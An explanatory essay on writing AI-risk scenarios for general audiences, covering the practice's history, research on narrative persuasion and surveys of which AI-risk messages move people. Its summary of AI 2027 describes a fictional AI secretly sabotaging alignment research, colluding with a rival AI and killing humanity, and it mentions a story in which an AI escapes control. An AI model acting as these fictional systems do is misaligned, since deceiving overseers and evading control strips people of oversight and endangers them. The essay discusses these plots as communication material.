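# Writing AI-risk scenarios for the general public

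## What these scenarios are and where the practice began

An AI-risk scenario is a step-by-step account of one possible future in which artificial intelligence does serious harm, told as if it had already happened. Forecasters started writing them to clarify their own expectations. Researchers, campaigners and workshop groups now also write them for people with no technical or policy background, because many of those people have heard that AI could be catastrophic but cannot picture how.

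On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade; Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints the posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Two days later, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views, and Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

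Other people wanted to know what, specifically, was supposed to happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. These categories still give readers no events to picture. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, Coxon said he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

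Part of the difficulty is that people have little to compare an AI catastrophe with. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, treats pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible dangers, which seems right, given that most adults have lived through a pandemic and seen footage of a mushroom cloud. Writers on AI risk have added to the difficulty. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the complaint that they describe in detail how models might grow into superintelligence but avoid saying specifically how those models would kill anyone. Percentages don't supply the missing detail. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Readers can learn from that figure how worried the researchers are, but not what the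 catastrophe would look like in daily life.

### Terms

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, preferably with a date or probability so that others can check it later. A scenario can also be a forecast if its author chooses each event because it seems the most likely next step. Many other scenarios describe events that their authors consider possible and worth preparing for but don't predict. A public-facing scenario is written for readers without a technical or policy background. A vignette is a very short scenario, often a page or less, of the kind that workshops and experiments use.

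In a general narrative, the author summarizes what companies, governments and AI systems do. The author can instead tell the story through an everyday protagonist, a main character with an ordinary job and family and no special role in AI. A general narrative might cover a wave of job losses in one sentence about unemployment and the government's response. With an everyday protagonist, the author might describe a payroll clerk's last week at work and include the government's response only as far as the clerk notices it.

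Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, and existential risk is its extreme form, where humanity dies out or never recovers. Societal risk is the risk of broad harm to work, relationships, trust or institutions without mass death. People in the field use these terms inconsistently. A much-quoted 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives called pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", though both are catastrophic risks by the definition above.

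Researchers who test how stories affect people often use four terms from psychology. Narrative transportation is a reader's absorption in a story, which combines attention, mental imagery and feeling. Identification means taking on a character's point of view and goals while reading. Psychological distance is how far away an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. For most readers, an AI takeover that begins in a foreign data centre in 2040 is distant in all four ways. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person than to a number of people.

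Researchers report the size of such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. They usually call 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve and a story shifts opinion by 0.2 SD, the average reader ends up above about 58% of the people who never read it, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

### Stories for planners

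Scenarios began as a tool for experts. The management magazine *strategy+business* traces the method to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. In his essay *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, Kahn treated plausibility to analysts and policy-makers as a great virtue in a scenario. But he warned them against considering only the most probable events, since history is full of sequences that nobody would have believed beforehand. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* notes that his book *On Thermonuclear War* also describes how ordinary people would live and rebuild after an atomic war. The book presents these descriptions, like its casualty estimates, as information for planners.

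The technique moved into business from the late 1960s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces this shift through company archives. The best-known corporate user was Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, a profile of Wack, gives his two tests of a scenario, which are what it leaves out and whether it leads to action. Wack wrote for managers who could change what Shell did, and the second test is much harder to apply when the reader is a member of the public who has just learned about superintelligence.

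### From forecasting exercise to public reading

The AI version of the practice was at first just as inward-looking. In June 2021 Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo ran a two-day online workshop for AI Impacts, a small group that tries to forecast the technology. Participants wrote future histories, which they called "vignettes" whatever their length, and criticized each other's. According to the announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), one goal was for participants to better understand their own views, and they did not need literary merit or creativity.

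Kokotajlo recalled in an interview with Jasmine Sun for *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that participants took the task in two ways. Some, including Kokotajlo, wrote a dated timeline running forward from the present. Many others invented a character and described a day in that person's life in, say, 2035. The general narrative and the everyday protagonist were therefore both there from the beginning, in the same online session, though it was the dated timeline that became famous.

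Kokotajlo expanded his own timeline into a blog post, *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026. He chose to write it partly because he thought that writing a concrete example teaches the writer something and that most serious discussion of the future is too abstract. He also objected that authors usually start with an ending and arrange events to reach it. He wrote for colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he then worked, and wanted a collection of such pieces for strategy discussions there. Newcomers would find the post difficult because it has no characters and they would have to make sense of a "prompt programming bureaucracy" as early as the 2022 section.

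Over the next few years, the stated reason for writing began to shift from the writer, the focus of the 2021 workshop notice, to the reader. In 2023, small groups wrote "failure stories", in which an AI project goes wrong one step at a time. LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, has more than forty posts under the heading *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, which its editors define as narratives that often serve to make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable".

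AI-risk scenarios reached a mass audience with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which its five authors published on 3 April 2025 through a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. They described it as a forecast and based it on trend extrapolations, war games and wide consultation. They also gave it a handsome website, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. In their introduction to the printed version, they wrote that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and that they hoped to start a broad conversation. Other people soon used the scenario for recruiting. Manuel, who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested sharing it especially with sceptics and people new to the subject. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people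 have read it, including the US Vice President, JD Vance.

In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research during 2027, while China, a few months behind, steals one of its models. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has developed its own goals and is quietly undermining the research that could expose them. Staff notice, someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and wins the trust of the government and the military. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that is actually a deal between themselves. In mid-2030 the system that results from this deal kills humanity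 with biological weapons and then settles space. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. The superintelligence that follows obeys the committee, which makes a deal with China's AI. Great prosperity follows, and a handful of people are in a position to keep control of everything.

*AI 2027* tells its story almost entirely in general terms. Ordinary people appear as a protest of 10,000 in Washington, poll numbers, and workers who are happy to lose their jobs because the AI is handling the transition so well. The AI Futures Project's longer account of the race ending covers the death of nearly everyone on Earth in two sentences, without naming anyone. This brevity is defensible in a forecast. Whether it works on readers who have never thought about AI is a separate question, which the authors were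 not mainly trying to answer.

Imitators were slow to appear. The authors had offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Kokotajlo told Sun that only about 15 people entered and that most of their work was weak. More scenarios appeared in 2026, beginning with AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new branch of the 2027 story with three rival companies instead of one. In July the same group published a successor, *AI 2040*. Coxon then resigned, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that an argument among specialists had since become a gut-level question for lawmakers and millions of ordinary people. By then, news desks were writing short catastrophe scenarios themselves.

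### Three purposes

People write these scenarios to work out what they expect, to inform readers, or to move readers to act. Most published examples combine at least two of these aims, and much of the argument over *AI 2027* comes from that combination.

Kokotajlo gives an example of the first purpose, which a scenario can serve even if nobody but its author reads it. While writing the 2021 post year by year, he had to ask what chatbots would reply once millions of people were asking them about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that users would then demand more personality. He told Sun he would not have had the thought otherwise.

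Informing is harder, because the reader has to come away with something true. Fiction is a risky way to do this. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) says that authors need to entertain, like to give AI a body, usually a robot's, and are rarely held to account if they mislead. Kokotajlo goes further and calls most fiction dangerous to learn from, since its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly. His remedy is to put dates on events so that critics can catch the mistakes.

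AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* disclaims any aim of moving people to act. It describes itself as neither a recommendation nor an exhortation, and repeats at the close of the slowdown ending that it is "a forecast, not a recommendation". Sun summarises critics who thought its authors had used their credentials to make doom look inevitable and had hidden how much people could still change. Kokotajlo worried instead that AI companies would quote the scenario to investors and use its race with China as an excuse for cutting corners. AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040* is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and its central proposal is a deal between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo defending the decision to recommend what would be good even though governments, the audience he has in mind, probably won't listen. A member of the public who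 is convinced by *AI 2040* can't sign a treaty, and is left with something like Forlini's question.

Writers addressing the public usually choose a danger to show first, then look for a character and a chain of events that leads to it. By the standard of the 2021 post, this is writing backwards. It is a reasonable way to inform or persuade if the events could really happen. But because the writer chose the disaster in advance, the story's ending is not evidence that such a disaster will happen, and the writer shouldn't present the story as a forecast.

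## Deciding whether a story is the right tool

Writers often choose a story over an argument because they expect it to change more minds. Psychologists have a detailed theory of how stories could persuade people, and many experiments have tested it. On average, stories are persuasive, but the effect is small and often not much larger than that of a plain explanation.

### How a story could change a belief

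An opinion article about AI in hospitals might argue that they rely too heavily on software that nobody fully understands. A story on the same subject might follow a night nurse who notices that the ward's new system has started changing patients' doses.

Someone reading the article knows that somebody is trying to convince them. According to Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, people often resist that kind of pressure by thinking up counterarguments. Someone reading the nurse's story pictures the ward and worries about whether the man in bed six has already had his injection, which leaves less attention for objections. This absorption is called narrative transportation. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, summarizes the standard theory, in which absorbed readers temporarily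 lose access to some of the real-world facts that contradict the story. For example, a reader who knows that pharmacists check doses might not think of it until the next morning.

The reader also begins to see the ward as the nurse does. Readers who identify with a character this way can take on some of the character's beliefs and goals, including the nurse's distrust of the software. Oschatz and Marker add that involvement with a character creates trust, which makes people more willing to accept a message that conflicts with their own views.

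Finally, the event should feel closer. A failure of "AI in critical infrastructure" could happen anywhere, to anyone, while the nurse's ward resembles one the reader has visited. Naming the patient may also help, through the identifiable victim effect. For writers on AI risk, this reduction in psychological distance may be the most attractive part of the theory, because their subject feels so remote to readers at first.

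The theory is plausible, but the evidence for its individual steps is weaker than the evidence that stories work. Oschatz and Marker used a statistical model to estimate how much of a story's advantage over a non-story message came from absorption. People reported being more absorbed in the stories, but absorption accounted for only about 0.01 SD of an advantage of roughly 0.14 SD, and for nothing detectable when researchers tested people again later. The estimate is rough because few studies had measured absorption, but it suggests that a gripping story won't necessarily be persuasive.

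### How large the effect is

A story's measured effect depends on what researchers compare it with. Comparing people who read the story with people who read nothing tests whether it works at all, but a campaigner choosing between a story and an essay needs to know which works better.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest meta-analysis on the subject (a meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies). It covers 77 randomized comparisons of films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story shifted people by an average of 0.24 standard deviations (SD) in the intended direction. The effect was 0.32 SD on beliefs, 0.28 on attitudes, 0.30 on intentions and 0.21 on behavior. An older meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect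 of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), found correlations of 0.17 with beliefs and 0.19 with attitudes. These convert to about 0.35 and 0.39 SD, somewhat larger than the 2025 estimates.

Two results from the larger study should worry anyone planning a campaign. The average effect was 0.32 SD in laboratories but 0.11 SD in field experiments, which are closer to ordinary life, and the margin of error for the field result included zero. People in a laboratory have agreed to sit through the whole story, whereas someone reading a scenario on a phone can stop after a paragraph. Also, only four studies measured changes in how important people think an issue is, and their average effect of 0.16 SD could easily be zero. Many AI campaigners want this change, since plenty of people already agree that AI is risky but then turn their attention to other things.

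Stories have a smaller or uncertain advantage when compared with a non-story message that contains the same information. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such comparisons and estimated an advantage of 0.23 SD for stories, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.60. Oschatz and Marker estimated 0.14 SD from a different set of 14 studies, nearly all about health. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, reported a correlation equivalent to 0.13 SD. At that size, the average person who got the story scores higher on persuasion than about 55% of those who got the plain version.

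Even this small advantage may not extend to beliefs. Oschatz and Marker found that stories did better on attitudes and intentions, but the difference for beliefs was a negligible 0.02 SD. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), a review of 30 earlier reviews, found that stories had an overall advantage, but the results were mixed when stories were compared with statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more on intentions. The two meta-analyses conflict on attitudes, but neither gives a writer much reason to expect that a story will be better than a good explanation at convincing people that something is true.

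Most AI-risk scenarios are text, and it is also uncertain whether stories work as well in print as in audio or video. Shen and colleagues found significant effects for audio and video but not for print. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference. In Oschatz and Marker's data, print did slightly better than video, though the gap could be chance. This mixed evidence is not a strong case against writing a scenario as text, but Rahmani and colleagues' averages may not apply to a written scenario because they include no written stories.

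Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract viewers, before any persuasion starts. Viewers in several experiments enjoyed the story more than the equivalent factual film. Someone who would never open an essay on AI control might well watch a thriller about it. This is probably the best general argument for fiction, and it is consistent with *AI 2027* having drawn millions of readers. However, none of the experiments let people decline the story or factual version they were offered, so nobody has measured how many more people a story attracts.

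### A story that people enjoyed and didn't believe

AI takeover awkwardly resembles the plot of a conspiracy thriller, in which something powerful works in secret against everyone else. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) tested whether such a thriller makes people more inclined to believe in real conspiracies. The study used an episode of *The X-Files* in which two FBI agents uncover a global elite using alien technology to take over the United States.

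In the first experiment, 37 people watched the 44-minute episode and then rated how much they agreed with certain claims, for example that some groups secretly possess extremely advanced military technology. Another 41 rated the claims before watching. Those who watched first agreed slightly less, averaging 4.35 on a seven-point scale against 4.83, although the difference could be chance. A second experiment with 166 people and a shorter clip found no difference. Viewers in both experiments rated the episode fairly high for enjoyment.

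Adornetti objects that the researchers didn't measure people's beliefs beforehand, so the two groups might have differed from the start. That is a fair criticism of the first experiment, which was small, but a weaker one of the second, where the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to believe in conspiracies. A bigger limitation is that the second experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger. Nera and colleagues calculated that no effect was 20 times as likely as a positive one, but they could have missed an effect of around 0.2 SD, which is typical for a story.

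Their explanations are still useful to scenario writers. Viewers who found the episode less plausible argued with it more as they watched, so the story had not stopped them from objecting. The episode also gave no good reasons to believe in its conspiracy. Nera and colleagues contrast it with *JFK*, Oliver Stone's film about the Kennedy assassination, which an earlier study found did change viewers' beliefs. Stone had presented the film as the product of rigorous journalistic inquiry, and unlike the episode, it did not involve aliens. The researchers also cite research suggesting that strong arguments in a story matter most when the audience starts out sceptical.

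People who already believed in conspiracies tended to enjoy the episode most, largely because they found it more realistic. An AI-risk writer could easily have the same problem and get enthusiastic comments from readers who were already worried.

### *The Day After*

Campaigners looking for a precedent often choose *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983, according to *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Brandon Stoddard, the executive who conceived it, wanted to show what would happen to ordinary Americans rather than how the war would look from the president's bunker, which is the same choice a writer makes by giving a scenario an everyday protagonist. Groups campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained advance copies and organized viewing parties, while supporters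 of nuclear deterrence feared it would turn the public against government policy.

People have since made large claims about the film's influence. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) features David Craig, a television producer and professor whose book on the subject is subtitled *How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) credits the film with helping to shift American strategy, and Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) gives it a major role in shaping public opinion.

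Overpeck concludes that the film drew many people into the debate but had little effect on public opinion about a nuclear freeze. Opinion may not have had much room to move, because some polls had already found support for a freeze as high as eight in ten the year before.

For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people had nuclear war more on their minds, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

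Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the film's enormous publicity, which seems the most likely explanation, though a before-and-after survey can't rule out the effect of other news from those weeks. For an AI campaigner, this means that a scenario may have much of its effect through the debate it starts, and very few scenarios start a national one. The loss of confidence is also a warning, because it is a known hazard of fear appeals, which try to persuade people by frightening them.

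In the popular version of the story, the film also changed Ronald Reagan's mind. Surveys can't test a claim about one president, and even if the film upset Reagan, a historian would have to separate its influence from everything else that happened that autumn. In September the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November, as Overpeck recounts, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. An adviser or an intelligence report could have influenced Reagan more than the film did. Campaigners can reasonably cite *The Day After* as proof that a story about ordinary people can get a whole country talking, but not as proof that such a story changes policy.

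### Climate stories and how long the effects last

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than nuclear war does, since many people see it as gradual and far away. But surveys of people who have seen a climate film are hard to interpret. Viewers of *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 Netflix comedy in which a comet stands in for climate change, were more concerned about the climate than people who hadn't seen it, but people who already cared about the climate were presumably more likely to watch it.

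Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who watches, so that any difference between the groups comes from the film and not from the kind of person who chooses it. In one of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues include, Bilandzic and Sukalla randomly assigned 257 students to watch either nothing or an edited version of *Hell*, a German post-apocalyptic film. Some versions were more engaging than others, and some emphasized human responsibility.

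*Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a meta-analysis of research on environmental messages, found that stories increased people's perception of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes less reliably, but worked better when they described the reader's own area. This last result suggests that a writer can make a risk feel closer without inventing a character. For example, a paragraph on how many people in the reader's town work in jobs that AI can already do might have some of the same effect.

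The best evidence on how long effects last comes from stories on all subjects, not only climate. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 SD immediately after a story and 0.20 SD in studies that waited between a week and two years. These figures come from different studies, so the small gap between them is weak evidence that effects last. When researchers tested people both soon after a story and much later, the effect almost always declined, though in some cases part of it lasted more than a year. The effects of non-story messages seem to fade at about the same rate. In Oschatz and Marker's data, stories still had an effect 0.16 SD larger than non-story messages at follow-ups averaging two months later. So a single scenario will probably lose force over time, but that isn't a reason to prefer an essay.

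### Scenarios as a way of finding out what people fear

A writer can also use short scenarios to learn what people already worry about. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, first asking for their general opinion of generative AI's impact and the reasons for it. About 43% of the answers contained nothing negative. The rest mostly named broad social harms such as job losses (13% of answers) or environmental damage (12%).

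Each participant then read one of 24 vignettes about Waso, an invented chatbot. In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for a recipe. Half the participants learned what went wrong (here, the recipe contained nuts), and the other half had to imagine a failure. Everyone then described a possible consequence. Across the vignettes, people named a much wider range of harms, including injuries, financial losses, false information and trouble at school or work.

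This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that scenarios make people more aware of risk. Participants were asked directly to name something harmful in the vignette questions, but only to give an opinion in the opening question. The 24 situations also differed widely, so answers would vary even if each participant thought of a single obvious danger. To isolate the effect of the scenario, researchers would have to randomly assign people to name harms either in the abstract or in a specific situation. Also, 93% of participants had used generative AI, and people who never have might find the vignettes harder to think about.

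In the study, the harms people feared depended on the story's setting. Two vignettes were meant to illustrate the same technical fault, a failure of common sense. The allergy vignette made people think of bodily injury, while the one in which Waso fails to name an African country for a quiz night made them think of wasted time and false beliefs. People also named similar harms whether or not they had learned what went wrong. A scenario set in a kitchen is therefore likely to leave readers worried about kitchens. If its subject is loss of human control over AI, the writer has to state that connection, because readers may not make it themselves.

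### The case for making an argument

A scenario shows one way events might go. A viewer can follow every step and still not know why anyone expects AI to develop dangerous goals, or whether the outcome depends on a specific mistake by one company. Someone who finds one event silly, such as the secret deal between the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027*, may dismiss the general concern too.

This is a reasonable objection to *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video based on *AI 2027* with more than 10 million views. The video team at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which made it, came to a similar view. They still found the scenario interesting, but felt that they had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to go through the whole argument at least once. They based their next film on a book that contains a whole argument.

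*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents its argument before its story. It argues that developers can't choose precisely what the AI systems they train will end up wanting, and that a system far more capable than people, with aims that don't include them, would win any conflict. The middle of the book is a story in which an AI called Sable escapes human control and eventually wipes out humanity. The book then returns to argument and calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Because the argument comes first, a reader who finds Sable's plan far-fetched still has to deal with the claim that some plan would work.

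The 80,000 Hours team kept both the story and the argument. Their film adapts the Sable story, explains the reasoning and brings in current research. It also features people with a range of views on the book, including a member of Congress and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and the presenters say where they disagree with the book. One commenter on the team's announcement couldn't see how Sable had stopped rival AIs, or why it did what it did near the end. Another liked the film but suspected that it was too technical for a general audience. A few comments can't show how the public reacted, but these illustrate two drawbacks of combining a story with an argument. Viewers may question the plot, and the argument makes the film harder to follow.

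Writers also have an ethical reason to include the argument. If a story persuades partly by making people forget their objections, it can persuade them of a false claim as easily as a true one. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so readers ought to have a chance to object. An argument gives them specific claims to reject, and a writer who is confident in the case loses little by including one.

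### A test for choosing

Before drafting anything, a writer can ask a few of the intended readers how AI might cause the harm in question, and then whether they think it could really happen, and why. Their answers usually point to the right tool:

- **They can't describe it, but have no particular objection.** Use a story, because what they lack is a picture.
- **They can describe it and think it's impossible.** Use an argument that answers the reason they gave. Another story would only show them something they have already rejected.
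- **They can't describe it and also doubt it.** Use both, with the argument next to the event that they find hardest to accept.
- **They can picture it, believe it and do nothing.** Use a story in which somebody like them does something useful, since stories have a better record on intentions than on beliefs.

A story may be the only way to reach readers who wouldn't open an essay, even when an argument would suit them better. The writer can then put the argument inside the story, for instance by having a sceptical character raise the obvious objection and get a proper answer.

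After drafting a story, the writer can cross out every invented event and read what remains. If the remaining text contains no reason to think the danger is real, the story can help people imagine the danger but shouldn't be the only thing they're given.

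## Choosing which risk to write about

A writer who has settled on a story still has to decide what goes wrong in it. AI could kill everyone. It could also cause a catastrophe that most people survive, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that cuts off power for weeks. Or it could do the kind of harm already in the news, such as replacing a clerk or drawing a lonely teenager towards suicide. Writers who fear extinction often have readers who fear something else, and campaigners disagree about whose fear the story should start with.

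### What readers already worry about

Most people agree that the risk of extinction from AI matters when a pollster brings it up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to put more pressure on governments over AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child would form a romantic relationship with an AI.

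In focus groups, people who talked about work often brought up respect and being replaceable. A story about AI and jobs could therefore follow a worker who keeps their salary but is no longer consulted by anyone.

The survey's figures on loss of control are harder to use. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it, among other polls, as evidence that concern is holding steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder, cites the same foundation's survey as evidence of a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two accounts may be based on different questions, but until someone explains the gap, a writer shouldn't rely on either number.

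### Eighteen messages

People can worry about something and never act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

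When people rate messages one at a time, many give everything a high score. The researchers avoided this with maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which forces people to choose. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, selected at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

Suppose one question shows messages about layoffs, a chatbot that harms a child, a virus designed with AI, and human extinction. A respondent picks layoffs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. These two choices give us five of the six possible comparisons, because layoffs ranked above the other three messages, and the chatbot and the virus both ranked above extinction. Answers to other questions can fill in the sixth, between the chatbot and the virus. A message's simple score is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks. If 100 people see the layoffs message,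 and 45 pick it as most compelling and 15 as least, it scores +30 out of 100. In the actual survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Scores of this kind only compare messages with each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the average score is about zero whether the messages are all excellent or all useless. So a message can come last and still persuade people.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

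In Trippenbach and colleagues' study, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although they write in their abstract that it did worst in every group. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality.

### Why extinction might have come last

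Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people don't respond well to warnings of extinction. They take all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the reasons apply to messages about AI.

People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death hold more tightly to what they already believe and reject the message. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might catch someone's attention and then lead them to dismiss the book.

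People are also bad at imagining exponential growth. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that. The last square alone needs more than nine quintillion grains, which hardly anyone would guess. Much of the plot of *AI 2027* depends on AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. Trippenbach and colleagues think that readers who expect steady progress dismiss such a story as unrealistic.

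Finally, readers have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Many readers have feared for a job, and any parent can imagine losing a child. As evidence, the researchers point to Google searches for "AI suicide", which rose sharply in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed low even during the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. These data stop a year before Coxon's resignation, so they can't show current interest in AI extinction.

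The survey results fit some of these reasons better than others. Death doesn't put people off every message, although a stranger's death may be easier to think about than one's own. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which kill people on an enormous scale, did better than messages about extinction, and focus group participants kept bringing up Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had also killed himself. Trouble grasping exponential growth could explain why a reader struggles with *AI 2027*, but a one-sentence message gives readers little to calculate. The lack of personal experience fits best, since jobs and children are the most familiar of the six themes.

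A simpler explanation is that people don't expect AI to kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues cite opinion research in which both experts and the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely. People choosing which message would get them to write to a politician will naturally pass over one about an event they don't expect. If that is the main problem, readers need an argument that a catastrophe could happen more than they need a vivid description of it.

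*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a reason that matters more for stories than for slogans. A story needs somebody to rescue, and if everyone dies, readers have no survivor to hope for and no part to play. The post credits this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues, but their third reason is different. The idea is still sensible. A writer can partly avoid the problem by ending the story before the outcome is certain.

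### The trouble with *The Day After*

Like an AI catastrophe, nuclear war is abstract for most people and could kill almost everyone, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* as a film that changed opinion and policy. In a footnote, they explain that it worked because viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Anti-nuclear campaigners could therefore rely on memories of real attacks, while AI campaigners have no comparable memories to draw on.

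The film's measured effect on opinion was smaller than this account assumes, though it did prompt national discussion. The explanation also fits the film's American audience less well than it would a German or Japanese one, because few Americans had been in an air raid. Most knew about bombed cities from photographs, newsreels and relatives who had served abroad. If that was enough, readers may only need some picture of a disaster, rather than experience of one. People writing about AI risk can also use images readers already have, such as the empty streets of the COVID-19 pandemic or a long power cut.

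### From sentences to stories

These results are weak evidence that scenario writers should avoid writing about extinction. The survey tested single sentences, which work better for subjects that readers already know. Someone who reads "AI could take your job" thinks of their own office and mortgage, but "AI could end humanity" brings little to mind without the concrete details that a scenario would supply.

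Research on climate change suggests that adding such details can change how people respond, even when the subject stays the same. The Society Pages describes an experiment in which people watched either a fairly abstract video about climate change or one about villages that could be destroyed. Those who saw the villages were angrier, and more of them said they were willing to do something about climate change.

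A story can also have a much larger effect than a statement of fact. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, ran an online experiment with about 6,000 people on the Inflation Reduction Act, a US law that funds climate measures. People's belief that government responds to citizens rose by only 0.07 SD when they learned about the law, but by 0.5 SD when they watched a short fictional story about climate campaigners, loosely based on the law's history. The story also increased donations to lobbying organizations by 19%. The small effect of the plain facts was therefore a poor guide to the effect of the story. However, the effect was unusually large for a story, and this one was about people whose campaigning is part of the background to a real law. It would be hard to write an extinction scenario with such an encouraging plot.

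The only message in the MaxDiff survey that resembled a story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored badly. It pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme, whose other two messages averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that tangible messages work better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling". But readers of this message don't know who is speaking or what happened, so they have nobody to identify with. The result is a reason not to put a line of dialogue on a poster, but it is little evidence about how well a two-page scenario would work.

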